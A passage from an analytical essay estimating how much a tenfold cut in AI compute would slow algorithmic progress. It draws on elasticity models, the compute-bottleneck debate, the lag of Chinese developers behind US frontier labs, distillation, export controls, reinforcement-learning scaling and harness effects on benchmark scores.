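A is the current level of software efficiency and θ is a constant. Research effort combines experiment compute with labour (the thinking, planning and coding that people and, increasingly, AI agents do). Doubling both inputs doubles the effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 because teams that work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Dividing by A^β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve.

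As ideas have become harder to find, developers have compensated by increasing their research effort every year, and a cut would end those increases. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which λ is about 0.95 times β. Suppose λ is 1, software efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year, and research effort halves and stays there. Software efficiency would then grow about 1.6-fold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the second. Over the two years, developers would make about eight months of normal software progress, compared with twelve months if progress continued at a steady half speed. A company that kept hiring would do somewhat better.

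### What a tenfold cut does to research output

The elasticity of research output to compute measures how strongly output responds when only experiment compute changes. With an elasticity of 0.6, a 1 percent fall in compute lowers output by about 0.6 percent. For large cuts, the formula is:

fall in research output = (fall in experiment compute)^elasticity

| Fall in experiment compute | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.6 | Elasticity 1.0 |
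|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.9-fold | 6-fold |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 20-fold | 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 20-fold |
| 100-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |

An elasticity of 1 would mean that all experiments are equally useful and nothing can substitute for them. The true value is probably lower, because a team that can run only a tenth of its experiments will drop the least promising ones first.

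If software efficiency normally grows sixfold a year, making up for a tenfold cut takes 2.6 years at an elasticity of 0.3, about five years at 0.6 and thirteen at 1.0. The row for a sixfold cut applies to developers that stop serving customers, and the row for a twentyfold cut applies to those that must give customers most of the remaining chips. Experiments would lose even more computing power if a developer kept its largest training runs.

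### Is compute the bottleneck?

Most of the debate about this comes from a different question, whether AI systems doing AI research could set off an intelligence explosion without new chips. Sceptics answer that machine learning is an empirical field, so past some point, adding researchers doesn't help if there isn't enough computing power to run their experiments.

Epoch AI formalised this argument using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits how fast research can go. In US manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, and compute and labour now mattered equally, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold.

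Tom Davidson disagrees in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. He points out that the manufacturing estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that they cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can also adapt in ways that have no close equivalent in manufacturing, by running smaller experiments, stopping failing ones early and optimising every layer of the code. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow while the number of chips stays fixed.

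Davidson finds it implausible that the ceiling is below ten times today's speed, and he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But he gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

The two sides disagree much less about the effects of a compute cut than about an intelligence explosion. The table applies the formula they both use, with compute and labour given equal weight at the start.

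| How easily labour replaces compute (σ) | Top speed with unlimited researchers and today's compute | Slowdown with today's researchers and a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 3.2-fold |
| 0.83 | 32 times today's | 3.6-fold |
| 0.71 | 6 times today's | 4.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 5.5-fold |

Davidson's preferred range implies that algorithmic research would slow by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6, and the manufacturing figure implies a factor of about four. A tenfold cut in compute changes the ratio of compute to labour by only one order of magnitude, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many.

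The assumption that labour and computing power matter equally affects the result about as much as σ does. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which labour accounts for two thirds of research effort. With that share and σ at 1, a tenfold cut in computing power would slow research only about 2.1-fold.

On the other hand, one of Davidson's arguments applies poorly to a cut in computing power. He notes that economists find that inputs are easier to substitute over long periods, because firms gradually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and he expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise within days or weeks. Human researchers who lose 90 percent of their chips on short notice would take much longer, and the cut would last only a year or two.

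### Thought experiments about slow companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports Davidson's side by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers, 10 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common standard) and a year to work. SlowCorp has 500 million chips but only one week, and 800 researchers, none better than today's median. AutomatedCorp has 50 years to spread its compute over and 200,000 researchers, all as good as the best hundred in the world.

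The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. If having less labour and time slows research that much, having more should speed it up similarly, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The post's best guess is about twenty times as fast.

The comparison holds compute constant, so it is only indirect evidence about a cut. But if extra labour is so valuable, compute can't be nearly all that matters, and an elasticity close to 1 looks too high. The post also discusses an objection that is more worrying for a cut, which is that companies may already have a sensible balance of chips and staff, so losing either could hurt far more than gaining it would help. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its harvest, but a hundred times as much water would hardly increase the harvest.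 The post's response is that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition model AlexNet, so AI research does not seem to need one narrow ratio of chips to people.

Commenters on the post object that algorithmic progress is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. That number hasn't grown the way total compute has. One commenter doubts that any number of experiments on GPT-2-sized models could have led to tool use or reasoning models, because models that small cannot learn those skills. Davidson answers this type of objection by arguing that near-frontier experiments became scarcer over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

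A developer could partly avoid this problem by shrinking its largest training runs tenfold as well. It could then run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each would be smaller too. A reply in the same discussion proposes that AI researchers choose a smaller training run and find the best algorithms for it. But those algorithms may not be the best ones for the large runs the developer wants to return to.

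AI agents would make the slowdown worse. A cut leaves human researchers in place, at least at first, but agents need the same chips as experiments. If a company had automated all of its research, the cut would reduce both its AI labour and its experiment compute tenfold. Since doubling both inputs doubles research effort, this would reduce research effort tenfold, however easily one input replaces the other. The only offset would be that fewer agents duplicate less of each other's work. Economic models are only beginning to cover this case. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves out experiment compute, while noting that it could be a bottleneck.

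### What companies' spending suggests

Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu tested this with 27 company-years of data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

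With research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The estimates differ so much because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment of frontier size became more expensive. If compute and labour matter equally, a tenfold cut in compute slows research about 2.2-fold when σ is 2.58, and a tenfold fall in near-frontier experiments slows it tenfold when σ is 0.

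Neither number is very reliable. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could make the near-frontier estimate "badly wrong", because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The ratio does seem to vary. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took up more than twice as large a share of research spending at MiniMax as at OpenAI.

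The higher estimate is fragile too. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu dropped the years before 2020, and to just below 1 (0.89) when they calculated compute prices differently.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best remedy. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. Without such trials, the history of discoveries is probably a better guide than company accounts.

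### How much compute past advances needed

The MIT paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* changed one component of a small modern transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same quality. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold.

At 2023 compute levels, the team attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two advances that help larger runs more. Switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold. For tiny runs, the team estimates that all algorithmic advances from 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

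The rule about model size and data also shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using relatively little of any extra compute to train on more data. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of their test models, and in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The MIT team concludes that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress and make the most important advances harder to recognise. Its study covers only advances up to 2023.

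*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known advances by whether they help at any scale or mainly at large scale. It puts the transformer in the large-scale group, with an efficiency gain of 20- to 50-fold, along with mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few specialised parts for each piece of text and gain about sevenfold. Advances that help at any scale include layer normalisation, which stabilises training, and FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in transformers.

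They then trained small language models of two sizes. Together, the advances expected to help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The advances expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and the larger one only about as good as the baseline. This fits their theory but doesn't show that those advances help at larger scales. Some of their classifications are also disputable, since the MIT team counts mixture-of-experts as a twofold gain at every size.

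Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, summarises this research as showing that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. This looks too strong, at least for finding them, since the inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. The *Slow corporations* post implies that OpenAI had the equivalent of 300,000 to 600,000 H100s in 2025. With a tenth of that, it could still have run several thousand eight-chip projects at once.

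Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his caps apply to each project, while Buterin's cut would shrink total compute, so a company could still run almost any one project but far fewer of them. His figures also understate how much compute companies use, because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work the papers built on, and later tests at full scale. He covers only advances that open models use. Among advances that needed significant compute, the amount of compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold cut would return a project's compute budget to its level about two and a half years earlier.

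### What researchers expect

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on going faster was the time experiments take to run. In another survey, which Davidson cites, the median guess of eight researchers was that raising every researcher to the level of a company's best would speed up progress sixfold. These views are consistent, because a better researcher gets more out of each experiment.

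The survey behind the AI 2027 forecast comes closest to covering a cut in computing power. One calculation from its answers gives an elasticity of research speed to compute of 0.43, so a tenfold cut would slow algorithmic research about 2.7-fold. If AI agents did all the research, the cut would also reduce labour, and the same calculation gives an elasticity of about 0.73, or a slowdown of more than fivefold.

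Older surveys covered the wider field. The more than 500 AI researchers surveyed for *Resource Democratization* worried more about talent and data than about compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the researchers who use the most compute are the most concerned about lacking it. Frontier developers use more than anyone, so the average researcher's lack of concern is weak evidence of how well frontier developers would cope.

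For a developer whose researchers are mostly human, an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.6 seems most plausible, so a tenfold cut in computing power would slow algorithmic research two- to fourfold at first. The evidence is weak enough that a fivefold slowdown would not be surprising.

### What would continue on a tenth of the chips

The cut would least affect research on making the same calculations run faster. FlashAttention gives the same mathematical result as the method it replaced, so checking that models still learn doesn't take a long training run. A quarter of the advances in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no operations to develop. Some needed many chips for short tests, but ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used the equivalent of only about 50 H100s.

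Changes to single components of a model would also continue, because their benefits look similar at every size. They would probably bring modest gains that overlap. The changes that the MIT team tested together made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7 times. Some work on training data would also continue, but people would still need chips to find out which data helps.

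The cut would hinder experiments on the most capable existing models more. A researcher studying how reinforcement learning changes such a model has to run the full model, so each experiment would need about as much computing power as before and the company could run far fewer. Researchers could do some of this work on smaller models, but they couldn't use them to study skills that only the large ones have.

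Research that needs the computing power available before the cut would mostly stop. A developer could not check whether a new design beats the transformer on the largest training runs, or debug a training method for 100,000 chips with only 10,000 running. The resulting delay would depend partly on luck. The MIT team identified only two advances from this kind of research between 2012 and 2023, so a cut of one or two years might fall between advances and delay none. But a researcher might also test the next one on a few dozen chips during the cut, get a disappointing result and drop it.

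## What do developers with far less compute achieve?

No frontier developer has ever lost 90 percent of its chips for a year. The nearest real cases are companies, most of them Chinese, that have always worked with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Their best models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months. That gap probably understates the delay from a tenfold cut to every developer, because these companies learn a great deal from the leaders, and if all developers were cut at once, none would be ahead for the others to learn from.

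### How much less compute they have

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI's advantage was larger, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China.

Epoch AI also estimates the compute behind individual models and scores them on its capabilities index.

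| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai (China) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

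Kimi K2.5 is the best comparison. Moonshot released it less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 1.8 points lower than GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. Grok 4 used far more compute than either model and scored below both, probably because xAI used its compute inefficiently.

Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The Chinese developers may also have more compute than they appear to. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted US chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

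### How far behind they are

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed models by four months is the shortest of the widely cited lags. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model only has to come out ahead in 5 percent of the statistical resamplings. If its central score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

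The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. It gave models 70 short security tasks and had them attack simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a US model released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI trusts the network results less because it has few such tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its own index of cyber skills at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

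In the AI Futures Project's judgement, China is four to eight months behind the United States in overall capability. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a smaller developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that its model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

Tests that developers cannot prepare for tend to show longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, including two with private questions, and found a lag of about eight months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because the outside companies that host open models for private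 tests sometimes run them badly.

How far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, trails the US frontier depends heavily on the measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and agent tasks. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

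Both figures measure how long ago the leaders were where Kimi K3 is now. scaling01 instead projected how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026. The projection for Moonshot and Z.ai was almost nine months, with a range of about six and a half to twelve and a half. If the gap is growing, this projection is the better guide to how late the next capability will arrive, but it is a forecast and depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

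All these lags are measured from public release dates. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and companies sometimes never release their strongest models, so the true lag is probably somewhat longer.

### What followers get from the leaders

Followers can distil the leaders' models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in this way. Distilling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took only about 4 billion.

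Distillation saves more compute when the new model has to match its teacher on only a narrow set of skills. When Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models learned from R1, the pretraining compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on a test of advanced science questions and by orders of magnitude on a maths test. Savings across many skills are smaller. Epoch AI gives the example of Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, partly because of distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

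Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 gives a similar answer. If software efficiency rises sixfold a year, developers would have needed about 2.3 times less compute to match GPT-5 by the time Kimi K2.5 came out. Kimi K2.5's slightly lower score accounts for roughly another factor of 1.7, by the formula Ho and colleagues used. Together these explain about a fourfold saving, but Moonshot used eleven times less compute. The remaining factor of almost three could come from distillation, tuning to the benchmarks, Moonshot's own ideas or an error in the speculative figure for GPT-5.

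If distillation does make a follower's compute go three times as far, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute performs like one with almost a third. Its lag then reflects roughly a threefold shortage, and a tenfold shortage without distillation would cause a lag nearly twice as long. The Institute for Progress reaches about the same ratio using a different method. According to Heffernan, it estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage would put the United States about 13 months ahead without distillation, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half, to the observed lead of about six and a half months.

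Distillation seems to explain only part of what Chinese labs achieve with less compute. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts thought this did not fully explain the companies' progress. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz attributes part of that model's success to distillation from Claude but calls it "nothing close to the whole story". Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, so some of its improvement came from scale.

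Followers also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. In biology, academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design.

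Copying a method saves less than one might expect, because the developer copying it still has to make it work. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much of their research budgets on experiments, which they would hardly do if they could simply adopt finished methods. The leading developers copy too, since DeepSeek and others publish their methods.

The gaps look widest in skills that followers would find hardest to copy. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. American companies limit what their models will do for hackers, so followers have less hacking output to train on. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 also trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set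 of very hard maths problems. But tuning models to popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so these results don't establish how much distillation matters.

Followers have not overtaken the leaders, which is the clearest sign that they depend on the leaders. When Epoch AI compared the United States and China, every model that had led its index since 2023 was American. DeepSeek has invented important ways to save compute, but most of the biggest advances, such as the transformer and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most chips.

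### What export controls show

US export controls are the closest thing to an experiment in taking compute away, but a weak one. The US tightened its chip restrictions in 2024, and the lag of Chinese models showed no clear jump afterward. They had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps between four and fourteen months. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose only slightly, from three months in the period before late 2025 to four months in 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell.

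One reason is that Chinese companies still had access to chips. They trained models in data centres abroad. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both would cut the total by a little under half, far less than 90 percent.

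The newest export controls are already having some effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. He blames a crackdown on distillation and China's immature chips as well as export controls, so even if the forecast comes true, it will be hard to tell how much of the extra lag comes from lost compute.

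Company leaders' remarks are not a reliable guide either. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, said early in 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. But in June, when Elon Musk predicted a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

### A floor for the delay

The Institute for Progress figures are for a 16-fold compute gap. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, as it does in Ho and colleagues' formula, a tenfold gap would produce a lead of about five and a half months with distillation and about eleven without it.

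The AI Futures Project estimates that if US developers stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, although it is only four to eight months behind. Chinese developers would then take a year to make four to eight months' worth of progress, a slowdown factor of 1.5 to 3. The same slowdown during a one-year cut would cause a delay of four to eight months. The estimate is a guess by people who favour slowing AI down. Chinese developers could also distil stronger American models until they caught up, which a frontier developer under a global cut could not do.

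A frontier developer would have some advantages over today's followers. It would start the cut with its best model already trained and staff who know how to train at the largest scale, so it would fall behind gradually and might not lose the full five and a half months in the first year. The shortage might also push it to look for ways to save compute that it had little reason to seek before. Epoch AI thinks scarce compute pushes the smaller companies to try risky ideas for saving it.

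However, the followers' compute has kept growing. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap between followers and leaders has stayed about the same size, which means that followers have expanded almost as fast as the leaders. A developer whose chips stay fixed at a tenth of the old number would have neither that growth nor a stronger model to learn from.

About five months is therefore a reasonable minimum for the delay from a one-year cut. If the estimates of what distillation contributes are right, the delay could be nearly twice as long. The cases are much weaker evidence about a second year, because none of these companies has had to go two years without adding compute.

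## How far could existing models be improved without large training runs?

Developers could keep improving their existing models, in some cases with very little compute. They can train a model further, give it better tools and memory, let it compute for longer on each answer, run several copies together, or use it to teach a model that needs less compute to run. In the first year of a cut, these methods would probably advance the abilities of the best models by one to three months of normal progress, and by less in the second year. They could do much more to reduce the compute needed to match today's best results.

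### What such gains were worth in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave these improvements a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If an improved model trained with compute C performs as well as an unimproved model trained with compute C′, then

gain = C′ ÷ C

Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 on the tests in question, and some had a gain above 20.

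| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores many steps and reflects on its mistakes | over 10 on coding | none | 80 times |
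| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold in a normal year. At that rate, a gain of 5 on every task would equal almost six months of progress, and a gain of 20 would equal more than ten months.

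But most of these gains were narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, and Toolformer hardly improved at translation even though it had a translation tool. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, and researchers tend to publish the tests that make their method look good. When Davidson's team redid the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, newer models showed smaller gains. The team also suspected that combining several techniques on one task brings diminishing returns.

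Developers have also already made many of the improvements that don't require large training runs. Current models follow instructions, search the web and reason at length without special prompting. A developer that lost its chips in 2026 would need new techniques, or better versions of the old ones, to improve its models further.

### Reinforcement learning is no longer cheap

Much of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into having the model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers initially needed little compute for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That was 3.75 percent of the compute used for its pretraining, and 1,000 chips could have done it in about four days. But a chart that xAI showed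 at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also gives poor returns on additional compute, according to Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), which compares OpenAI's reasoning models. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a competition maths exam from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent.

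The early gains from reinforcement learning took little additional compute because developers had been using almost none for it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds 9 percent to the total. If the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concludes that such increases will soon be impractical, and they would be impossible for a developer that had just lost 90 percent of its chips.

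Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Both points seem right. Ord's exchange rate depends heavily on a few charts from one company, which removed some of the numbers from the axes. Developers may also have found more efficient methods since then.

Later work supports the general pattern of shrinking returns. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. This rule predicts scores at twice the compute well in maths, but less well in coding and planning.

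The rule gives a rough idea of what a cut would do. Suppose a developer had given its best model three months of reinforcement learning at full capacity. Another year at full capacity would bring the total to five times the original amount, while a year at a tenth of capacity would bring it to 1.4 times. Since log 1.4 is about a fifth of log 5, the developer would get about a fifth of the improvement it would get at full capacity. Better training methods would increase the improvement in both cases, but the cut would also make them harder to find. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, each method has its own performance ceiling, and a method that looks better at small scale can turn out worse at large scale.

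A developer with a tenth of its chips could still fine-tune its best model on good examples from one field, using a small fraction of the computing power that the original training took. If the cut is meant to prevent a specific danger, such as help with hacking, how much fine-tuning could improve the model in that field matters more than the model's average score.

### Tools and memory

Scaffolding, the software around a model, can improve results without any training. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules players must work out as they play. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, with two different harnesses (the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves). With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider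 Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of each full test.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
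| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Better memory raised the best score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent and lowered the cost. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the better harness and reasoning switched off scored 34 points higher than Astra with the standard harness at maximum effort. Improvements that save compute would still be easy to use after a cut in computing power.

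OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the cause, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

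However, OpenAI had already been using both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, so its customers already had most of the benefit. The jump shows how much a generic harness can understate a model's ability, but it is a poor guide to how much developers could still gain during a cut. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with the standard harness, so most of the improvement to Astra's 62.7 percent came from a better model. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

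Existing models could probably still improve on longer, messier tasks. Astra wrote its own maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games when ARC Prize let it run code. People and agents could keep building tools like these during a cut, although they would need some inference compute to test each one on the full model.

### More computation per answer

A model can also reason for longer, or make many attempts and submit the best. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that reasoning models gained as much on three maths and science tests as they would have from 10 times the training compute. On the thirtyfold scale, that would be about eight months of normal progress if it applied to every task. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, a small coding model that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat a model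 that had 100 times its training compute but generated only a thousand.

Groups of agents use compute in much the same way. One copy of the model splits up a job, others do the parts, and the first collects the results. Twenty agents use at least twenty times the compute of one, since they also process each other's messages. They may finish sooner, but that doesn't reduce the number of operations.

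A cut in all compute differs most from a training ban in how much compute it leaves for running existing models. Under a training ban, a developer with 100 units of compute, 40 of them for customers, could use all 100 to run its existing models and give each customer request 2.5 times as much compute as before. After a 90 percent cut, it would have 10 units, so even if it gave up research entirely, it could give each request only a quarter as much as before. That is a tenfold difference between the two cases, and on the o1 exam a tenfold difference in inference compute corresponded to a difference of about 30 percentage points in the score.

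How much the cut would hurt depends on whether recent progress came from spending more on each answer. Ord treats reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make long reasoning productive, which improves results but makes the model much more expensive to use. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost for work at each model's 50 percent time horizon had not risen across successive frontier models. When it capped AI spending at a thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

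Larger tasks also cost more when people do them, so Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts a gain as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. This seems the better definition for judging the effect of a cut in computing power. If recent progress came mainly from using more compute per answer, a 90 percent cut would undo some of it. If Redwood is right that it came mostly from better models, today's models would keep most of their abilities on a modest compute budget, but further progress of that kind would need training.

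Ord acknowledges a common counterargument, that reasoning models with their thinking turned off still beat their base models on maths and science tests. So at least part of what reinforcement learning adds is in the model itself, and using it takes no extra computing power.

Extra computation also runs out of steam. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

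### Best results and cheap results

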